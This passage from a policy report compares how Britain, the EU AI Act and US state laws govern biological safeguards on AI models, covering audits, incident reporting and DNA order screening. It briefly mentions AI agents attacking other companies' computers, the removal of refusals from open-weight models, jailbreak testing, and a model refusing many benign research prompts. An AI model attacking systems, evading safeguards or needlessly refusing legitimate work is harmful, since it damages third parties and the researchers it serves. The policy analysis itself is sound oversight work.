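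Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". His plans included exploring ways to identify and report serious AI incidents through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that incident reporting might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services, not to AI companies.

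For biological safeguards on AI models, Britain's answers to the five questions are therefore short.

| Question | Britain in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer, with advice from the AI Security Institute |
| What triggers a duty? | Nothing; the institute tests a model when the developer agrees to share it |
| Who checks compliance? | The institute tests safeguards, but has no legal standard to hold them to |
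| What happens on a breach? | No penalty; the developer may fix the fault or leave it |
| How fast can the rule change? | The institute can change a test at once, but a binding duty on developers would need legislation |

The government has admitted that this leaves a gap. In its July 2026 progress report on biological security, it acknowledged that technology was developing faster than traditional policy frameworks could adapt. It planned to review whether guidance for holders of genomic data should become law, and to consider the same step for screening DNA orders. It also promised to "scope options" for legislation on the risks of AI-enabled biology, as soon as Parliament had time. Scoping comes before a bill is drafted, so a binding duty is unlikely to come soon. Keir Starmer's government made that commitment shortly before it left office, and Andy Burnham's government is now responsible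 for carrying it out.

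## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has a binding law, while Britain and the US federal government rely mainly on developers' cooperation. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act states developers' duties in general terms and leaves most of the technical detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can have the Code rewritten without a vote in the European Parliament. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, which the Act calls providers.

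### How a model comes under a biological duty

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the main American threshold of 2023. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would be just over it, at 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

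Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, the Washington research centre where Batalis works. The article does not mention biology, but the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, covers it explicitly. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are one of four categories of risk that the Code singles out for particular attention.

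Developers who release a model's weights openly still have these duties. The Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. Someone who downloads such a model and removes its refusals, however, would usually not become a provider under the Act. The Commission's guidelines generally reserve that status for people whose changes use more than a third of the original training computation, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer therefore has to address the risk of such changes before release.

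In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter explain that they wrote its duties for only about 5 to 15 providers.

### One model's path through the Code

When a company that has signed the Code trains a chatbot that will cross the threshold, it first writes a safety and security framework describing levels of dangerous capability and the protections it plans for each. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such documents, so for them the Code mostly turned a voluntary practice into something a regulator can examine. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, with parts on monitoring, outside assessors and responsibility within the company.

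The company then works out how the chatbot could contribute to a biological attack and tests for this, which might involve virology questions, requests for laboratory protocols and an uplift trial. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often calls for methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The company uses the results to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, then compares the estimate with limits from its own framework. If the risk is above those limits, the company has to reduce it before going ahead. But the Code does not set the limits, so two companies could reach opposite decisions on the same test result.

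To reduce the risk, the company can filter training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, add classifiers or release the model in stages. Companies also use these guardrails voluntarily, and the Code lists them as examples without requiring any particular one. The company must also protect the model's weights against theft.

Outside evaluators must also test the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exemptions, one for a company that shows its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and one for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Even with these exemptions, the requirement goes further than Anthropic's policy, under which reaching a biological threshold does not trigger an outside review. The first exemption could cover many releases, because companies often release slightly improved versions of a model.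 That exemption depends partly on benchmark scores, and a small rise in a score may hide a larger gain in practical biology skills.

By the day it releases a model, the company must give the AI Office a model report that describes the tests, the remaining risks and the reasons for going ahead with the release. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months.

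After release, the company monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. A first report is due within 10 days if the model may have contributed to a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines run from the day the company learns that the model may have been involved. In biology, that could be months after an infection, and the company might never find out. A blocked attempt to make a pathogen would not count as a serious incident because nobody was harmed, although a report of one may be the most useful information a regulator could get. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposed a registry that would include such near misses.

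### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers biological risk, and not those on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign any of the Code, and so made no commitment under it on biological risk. It argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

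A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, non-signatories have to report how they intend to comply. The Commission then judges their alternative, using the Code as a reference. The main benefits of signing are less paperwork and more certainty about what the regulator will accept.

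Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

### What the AI Office can do to a developer

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

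The European Commission's power to test models goes well beyond any legal power that CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute has. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can request the same access to a model as the developer's employees, including the weights and the servers that run it. They can also make the company switch off logs that would show what they tested, which helps keep biological test questions secret. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence.

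A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings and can see the Commission's file. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. In principle, it can do this nearly as quickly as the United States imposed export controls in June 2026, but it must identify an apparent breach of a published law. The Commission cannot recall copies of an open-weight model from people's computers.

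The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical "compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where dialogue is not enough. Most of a model's safeguards may therefore change in private discussions, and outsiders will find it hard to tell a successful dialogue from a lenient one.

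### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler wrote that supervision had been very cooperative until then. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

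Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later told reporters that about 10 of the companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the safety questions covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on arranging an outside evaluation.

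The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents attacked other companies' computers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could recall their models "in extreme cases". Biology has had less attention. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the present risks are mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons are a more serious danger for the future. By early December, the Commission appeared to have announced no fine, recall or formal proceedings over a biological safeguard.

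The AI Office is still building its testing capacity. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced a three-year contract to supply the Office with biological evaluations, including SecureBio's test of practical virology, and to measure how human experts perform on them. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also setting up its own secure test environments. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that a panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and that people who work for AI developers can report violations to the Office confidentially.

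Staffing is a weakness at the AI Office. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 have to cover cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control as well as biology, so the Office will depend heavily on contractors such as SecureBio and on the developers' own reports.

### What the reports leave out

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, concluded that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk and what they tell the AI Office. Because GovAI belongs to the same group of contractors as SecureBio, it has direct knowledge of the system but also some interest in the EU asking for more evaluation.

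GovAI found that officials cannot easily compare different developers' biological evaluations, because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. For example, a company whose model raised novices' success rate at a task from 5% to 10% could report that the rate doubled, while a company whose model raised it from 50% to 60% could report an increase of only a fifth. The second model helped twice as many additional people out of every hundred, but its reported increase would look smaller. The companies may also use different kinds of baseline, with one comparing its model with an internet search and the other with last year's chatbot.

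Managed access programmes get less consistent scrutiny because most evaluations have focused on the standard public release. A company that tests its public chatbot with every filter running learns little about the version it gives to selected virologists, who meet fewer refusals and can do more with the answers. These users are far fewer and have been vetted, so lighter testing may sometimes be reasonable. But some of the working scientists in Anthropic's case studies might have passed such vetting.

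GovAI also found that the Office can see little of how companies monitor, escalate and respond to biological warning signs, before or after release. For example, an accurate report on Anthropic's public chatbot would not have revealed that the company's classifiers had failed on contractor platforms.

The study made nine recommendations and picked out five as priorities:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes
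- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release
- report how well safeguards work and how they hold up against attempts at biological misuse
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report biological uplift in a standard format

The last recommendation would probably bring the most benefit for the least effort. A company could still design its own trial, but it would have to state who took part, what the comparison group could use, and how often each group succeeded. Linking thresholds to named responses would demand more, because a company could no longer wait for the result before deciding how to respond. Some of the recommendations would also require the AI Office to issue new guidance or revise the Code.

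### Do small biological design tools escape?

The Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, and most biological design tools are probably not general-purpose in the Act's sense. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for ESM3, a protein design model. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, suggest its function and design new sequences, but it is unclear whether these are distinct tasks or variations on one.

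The Commission's guidelines suggest that such tools are not general-purpose models. They suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 instead produces protein sequences and structures. The guidelines also list models of the weather or of physical systems as examples that are not general-purpose. Hopkins (2025) wrote in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that the gap leaves highly capable biological models "completely unregulated".

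Qureshi and colleagues thought that even the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, met the computing part of the test, with 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This seems to be a mistake, because the rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> for the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report, well below the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold. Their figure fits much better with the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an API. The freely available version would then fail both parts of the test. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, which could cover many academic tools regardless of the guidelines.

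Yet the legislators did have biology in mind. An annex to the Act gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs the Commission can consider when deciding whether to designate a model. Qureshi and colleagues therefore suggest that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines to match. The EU could also add biological models to its export control list. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose would be the most secure solution, but also the slowest.

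ESM3 is an awkward test case because its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. The paper's risk ratings are also subjective. But the legal argument would also apply to a small tool trained on dangerous viral data. A sensible first step would be to revise the guidelines and designate only a handful of the most worrying tools. Placing a thousand academic tools under a Code written for about ten large companies would overwhelm the universities and the AI Office.

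### How fast the rules can change

The parts of the system change at very different speeds.

| What changes | Who changes it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A company's framework | The company, which informs the AI Office | Days or weeks |
| The guidelines | The Commission alone | Probably months |
| The Code | Experts convened by the AI Office, after which the Commission assesses the result | More than nine months for the first version |
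| The computing threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states' governments object | Drafting time, plus three to six months for objections |
| The Act | Parliament and the member states' governments, on a Commission proposal | Eight months for the amendments of 2026; over three years for the original |

The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, moved unusually fast because governments wanted to postpone other parts of the Act before those parts took effect. A power to update a rule quickly may also go unused. In its plans for implementing the Act in 2026, the Commission put enforcement procedures first and "de-prioritised" some other measures, Lexis+ reported.

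The Code's chairs doubted that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold would stay appropriate for long. It covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, and more cross it as training runs grow. Raising it could be a mistake for biology, even though the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that can help a novice grow a virus remains dangerous after a stronger one appears, so the biological duty should follow a fixed level of ability, much as Anthropic measures its CB-2 threshold against the AI of 2023.

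### Discretion and flexibility

Critics of the Act mainly object that developers set their own limits, choose their own tests and appoint their own outside evaluators. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, and the Code does not prevent a signatory from doing the same. It does require the company to tell the AI Office about such a change. The Office can now ask for the company's reasons and, if those reasons are poor, order it to reduce the risk.

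There is a good case for leaving the methods open. If the EU had fixed a biological test in 2024, it would probably have chosen written questions, on which the best models now beat experts. The eight-week laboratory trial of novices took place only in 2025. A company also knows its own model better than an official does. CSET judged that even with this freedom, the Code set a minimum standard far beyond industry practice at the time.

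The argument for flexibility is much stronger for how a company measures risk than for how much risk it may accept. Developers know more than officials about testing models, but they have no special claim to decide what danger the public should bear, and they profit from a lenient limit. The AI Office could leave the tests to developers and, within months, publish guidance on what level of biological uplift calls for stronger protection.

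| Question | The EU for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Act sets the duty and the Commission interprets it, but each developer sets its own biological limits |
| What triggers a duty? | More than 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Who checks compliance? | The developer and its outside evaluators, then the AI Office, which can test the model itself |
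| What happens on a breach? | Fines, orders to reduce the risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| How fast can the rule change? | Months for guidance or the Code, longer for the threshold or the Act |

The AI Office deals with general-purpose models directly, so national authorities in the member states have little part in regulating them. National authorities enforce the Act's rules for most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the Act does not cover AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so each government decides how its own biodefence laboratories use general-purpose models. Member states also fund much of the university research that produces biological design tools, and could make safeguards a condition of their grants without waiting for the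 EU to act. Rules on ordering DNA still differ between countries, though a proposed EU Biotech Act would set common ones.

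## State laws and licensed private auditors

Under both the EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord, developers choose the outside experts who check their work. In a more ambitious arrangement, a government would set a safety goal, license private bodies to check whether developers meet it, and withdraw the licences of those that did the job badly. This would make NTI's call to empower non-governmental bodies more specific. Illinois and California adopted parts of the idea in 2026.

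### How a regulatory market would work

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) worked out the idea in detail. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the arrangement would regulate. They thought that governments lacked the technical skill to turn legal aims into working requirements fast enough to keep up with AI, but that leaving the job to industry would let private companies decide how much risk the public should bear.

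In a regulatory market, the government decides on an outcome and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Every developer must buy oversight from one of them and may switch to another. The private regulator sets requirements, monitors the developer and can collect fines if the government authorises it. Hadfield and Clark wanted regulators to compete only on cost and efficiency. A regulator should not be able to win customers by being lenient, because it would risk its licence if it failed to achieve the government's outcome.

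They used biological weapons as an example:

1. The government announces when it will license red-teaming companies, and the date by which developers of frontier models, open or closed, must have a contract with one.
2. A group of experts judges the applicants against a general principle. Their testing should justify high confidence that skilled attackers cannot get a model to help terrorists make biological weapons.
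3. The licensed companies attack the models. The expert group keeps re-examining their methods and results, and makes the principle more precise as evidence accumulates.
4. If a company's work falls short, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

The third step makes the scheme agile, since the experts can change what counts as "high confidence" without a new statute.

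*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommended such a market for biosecurity safeguards in the United States. The federal government would define the safety outcomes, and auditors would test models against technical standards from NIST and CAISI. Developers would fund the system but could not choose their auditor or pay it directly. Auditors would earn high salaries and face limits on later joining a company they had audited. The proposal does not cover how an auditor would lose its licence, so those rules would have to come from Hadfield and Clark's fourth step.

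Taking the choice of auditor away from developers also removes much of the competition between auditors. In Hadfield and Clark's design, auditors keep their prices down and improve their methods because customers can leave. A public body that assigned auditors would have to compare their work itself and give more audits to the better ones. This is probably a good trade for biosecurity, because an overpriced audit costs a large company little, while a lenient one could miss a failure with catastrophic consequences.

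The Belfer Center also considered compulsory liability insurance, under which developers with better safeguards would pay lower premiums. But insurers would struggle to price the risk, and courts would first need clear rules on whether the developer, the user or someone else was responsible for any harm.

### What three states require

In 2025, California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, which it later amended. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the three laws share a core template.

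The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), New York also requires computing costs above $100 million. A university group with a small viral design tool would fall well outside all three laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the three states can use their models.

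The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers biological weapons through its definition of "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so is by "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. California and New York use very similar definitions.

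Illinois excludes information that people can already find in "substantially similar form" outside an AI model. The exclusion makes sense for a textbook fact, but much of a model's value to a beginner comes from choosing among public facts and correcting mistakes. A developer could argue that every sentence of an answer was already public, even if nobody had combined those sentences to address that user's problem.

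| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Reports to the state | Serious incidents within 15 days | Serious incidents within 72 hours, and a registration statement | Serious incidents within 72 hours, a yearly disclosure statement, and summaries of risks from internal use |
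| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois requires a developer's framework to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. As in the EU, the developer sets the thresholds. But it violates state law if it doesn't follow its own framework. It can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could have reworded its CB-2 threshold under this law too.

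Most incidents that a developer must report to Illinois involve actual harm, so a developer would probably not have to report a jailbreak that produced dangerous instructions but hurt nobody.

The fines are low for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, while EU fines can reach 3% of turnover. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for these penalties. A company that never filed its disclosure statement could owe the state $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of its share of the cost of running the programme. Developers may worry more about an auditor's published criticism than about the fine.

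### How California's certification scheme became voluntary

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep their records. Legislators then replaced the text with an AI proposal and later removed much of that proposal, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

In the bill's first AI version, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms. Each applicant would have needed a plan for reducing serious risks, including biological ones. These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If someone sued a developer for an injury or property damage, certification would have been a defence. An amendment weakened this protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which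 the person suing could rebut with evidence.

The final version became law in September 2026 without certification or the presumption. Instead, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designation and develop procedures for suspending or revoking a designation, considering grounds such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Developers do not have to hire one of these organizations. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. In a press release, the office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

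A smaller amendment, to the definition of an audit, may matter as much for biosecurity. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check on whether a model met the minimum safety requirements of state law. The final text defines it as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed for compliance, so an auditor could complete one without querying the model.

SB 813 contains no biological standard and no penalty for developers with weak safeguards. The original version offered legal protection to certified developers. This was a serious flaw because a careless certifier could have made it harder for victims to win compensation, but it would also have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. The final law removed that protection and offers little in its place.

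California enacted SB 813 and a companion law on registering AI auditors on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A July 2025 draft of the companion law would have let auditors enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by auditors. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on that version, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals Congress's annual funding for CAISI.

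### Auditing one claim

Suppose a developer claims in its framework that its biological classifiers run on every platform and that no expert has found a universal jailbreak in 100 hours of trying. An auditor would need records, tests and interviews to find out whether the safeguards work, but records are the only one of these that Illinois law clearly provides.

| What the auditor needs | What it would show | Access under SB 315 |
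|---|---|---|
| A list of every platform where the model runs, with settings and logs | Whether the classifiers were on all year | Yes |
| All red-teaming reports, including unpublished ones | Whether the company reported only its best results | Yes |
| Harmless test prompts that should set off the classifiers | Whether each platform blocks them now | No express right |
| A new attack by specialists the company did not choose | Whether the 100-hour claim survives an independent attempt | No express right |
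| Private interviews with engineers, reviewers and anyone who opposed the release | Exceptions and warnings that nobody wrote down | No express right |

The law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted copies of what the company published. An auditor could argue that this covers access to the model, or insist on tests and interviews in its contract. A company that disliked those terms could look for another auditor. The audit report must describe the methods used and the information reviewed, so readers could at least see whether the audit included tests of the safeguards.

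The records alone might have exposed the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms, provided the auditor asked for every platform's records. If a classifier is off on one of 20 platforms, an auditor who picks five at random has a one-in-four chance of finding the fault. Checking all 20 with a few test prompts would be quick and require little knowledge of biology. A fault could still go undetected for months between annual audits, so the company also needs an automatic alert for when a classifier stops running.

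The jailbreak claim is harder to verify. If specialists make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, they can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. But at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor should report how many attempts the specialists made and how skilled they were, because a "pass" alone would suggest more certainty than the test provides.

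### Lenient auditors

An Illinois developer chooses its auditor and pays it. The statute forbids them to have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

The Belfer Center points out that credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because they depended on fees from the firms whose products they rated. Hadfield and Clark add that the law shielded the agencies from liability for mistakes and that no government body formally oversaw them. In their model, the threat of losing their licences would give auditors the discipline the rating agencies lacked. Officials would have to watch perhaps five or ten auditors instead of a thousand companies, and the auditors would have a reason to expose competitors who cheated.

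This reply is weaker for biological weapons than for car accidents or bank fraud. Attacks are so rare that a careless auditor's clients would probably go years without one, just like a strict auditor's. The government could not tell the two auditors apart by waiting to see whether attacks occurred, so it would have to test them. For example, it could arrange with a developer's senior managers to switch off a classifier on an isolated test platform and see whether the auditor noticed. If an auditor repeatedly missed such faults, the government would have good grounds to revoke its licence.

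Auditors may also have too few customers for a healthy market. Hadfield and Clark acknowledged that two or three developers could not sustain competing regulators. Even with a dozen developers, a single client could provide a large part of an auditor's income. The mathematical study *Both eyes open* (2023) raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the new auditing firms. The Belfer Center proposes having a public body assign the auditors, which would address their dependence on a single client, and a licence could forbid AI companies from buying them.

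The two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show what can happen when the government neglects its own part in oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and Hadfield and Clark describe the agency's oversight as badly underfunded despite repeated warnings from government inspectors. Illinois reduces this risk by charging developers the cost of administering its law, but it does not license the auditors or assign any agency to repeat their work.

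### Expertise, secrets and paperwork

AI companies, government laboratories and auditors all need people who understand both virology and the ways users get past a model's safeguards. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, but does not require experience with biologists. A firm could meet that requirement and still be unable to judge whether an answer about growing a virus was correct.

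Hadfield and Clark expect compulsory contracts to attract investors, philanthropists and specialists to the field. That is plausible over several years, but it will not produce experienced virologists by January 2028. The Belfer Center's limits on later employment could also discourage people from becoming auditors, even if the pay is high.

Some existing firms have experience but may lack independence. Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to study how its models might help someone build a biological weapon, and Deloitte later bought the firm. Deloitte also graded the plans in Anthropic's uplift trial of Claude Opus 4. If Deloitte audited Anthropic's framework, it might have to judge evidence it had helped produce. SB 315 does not specify whether earlier consulting counts as a financial interest.

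Developers also have good reasons to limit what auditors take away, because attack methods and biological test questions could help a terrorist. Illinois lets developers keep documents on their premises, restrict copying and note-taking, and require confidentiality. These precautions are reasonable if auditors can still examine everything they need. Redaction is more troubling, because a developer may also redact the report it sends to the state. Another clause covers the case where officials have an unredacted version, but the law does not clearly entitle them to one. A few security-cleared officials could read the full report without much danger.

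The most serious objection is that auditors may check paperwork instead of performance. An Illinois auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law and its own framework. If the company committed to an easy test in its framework and passed it, the audit could be entirely favourable.

Checking paperwork has some value because companies are more likely to keep logs if they know an outsider will read them. Illinois also discourages exaggeration by penalising materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. But neither the checks nor the penalties establish that a safeguard is strong enough, so the state also needs a minimum standard of performance.

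Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that shows how officials can set measurable limits. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The questions cover prohibited content in general, but a similar pair of limits would suit biological classifiers. The second limit would protect researchers from needless refusals. The Anthropic model that declined about 43% of SecureBio's benign specialist prompts would far exceed it. A high refusal rate on harmful questions would not be enough to prevent misuse, because an attacker needs only one working jailbreak.

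### The proposal and the laws compared

| Question | Belfer Center proposal | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The federal government sets outcomes, with technical standards from NIST and CAISI | The legislature sets the duties; developers set their own thresholds | The same under SB 53; a state agency sets criteria for auditors under SB 813 |
| What triggers a duty? | Not fixed, but requirements would grow with a model's capabilities and the risks of its release | Computing power and revenue | Computing power and revenue under SB 53; nothing under SB 813 |
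| Who checks compliance? | A licensed auditor the developer does not choose | An auditor the developer hires | The state, with no compulsory audit |
| What happens on a breach? | Auditors can impose fines and requirements | Civil penalties of up to $3 million | Civil penalties of up to $1 million under SB 53; none for developers under SB 813 |
| How fast can the rule change? | As fast as NIST and CAISI can revise their standards | Developers can change their frameworks at any time; other changes need a statute | The agency can revise its criteria for auditors; other changes need a statute |

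Illinois officials must recommend any updates to the law in a yearly report starting in January 2029, but the legislature would still have to pass each change.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. Its July 2025 Action Plan urged federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and Executive Order 14365 later formalized this position, according to the Belfer Center. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, although a court can strike one down and Congress can override one. The draft Great American AI Act has almost no chance of overriding state laws in the current Congress. Illinois and California both passed new laws in 2026 despite the administration's opposition.

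There is a reasonable case for a single national rule, because pathogens cross state borders, federal agencies hold most of the classified knowledge about weapons, and developers should not have to run fifty different tests of the same model. So far, though, the common template has kept the differences between state laws fairly small. Overriding these laws without a federal replacement would also remove the only American audit requirement for frontier models before the first audit takes place.

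SB 315 could avoid that gap by allowing Illinois officials to let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's, if the federal requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are at least substantially equivalent. The White House Accord would probably not qualify, because it is a voluntary agreement. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, large frontier developers will need a disclosure statement on file in Illinois from 1 January 2027 and an independent auditor from 1 January 2028.

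## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Audits, classifiers and model tests apply to the AI system, but a virus designed on a computer can't infect anyone until a person makes it. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers had to make physical DNA from the AI's designs to learn which ones worked. Anyone who designed a harmful virus would also need physical DNA, which most laboratories order from a company.

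A DNA supplier can check an order without knowing whether the customer used an AI model, or which one. The same check applies to a design from a heavily filtered chatbot, an open-weight model with its refusals removed, or a biologist using a textbook. Screening also doesn't depend on AI developers' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the newest American screening rule puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of models or design tools.

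The 2025 laboratory trial of novices did not test DNA order screening, because the organisers stocked the laboratory. Outside the trial, a novice would also have to persuade a company to sell them the DNA.

### How a supplier checks an order

Suppose a university researcher orders a gene from a dangerous virus for a vaccine study. The supplier checks her identity and whether her institution exists and does this kind of work. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommends further checks when an order contains a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a guide from HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, suppliers and resellers should then verify every recipient, including both the person who pays for the material and the person who will use it.

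Screening software examines the ordered DNA sequence. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that under the 2024 US framework, suppliers were to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. A stretch was of concern if its closest known match came from a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list, unless an identical stretch also occurred in something unregulated. Without that exception, suppliers would flag many harmless orders, because dangerous microbes share genes with harmless relatives.

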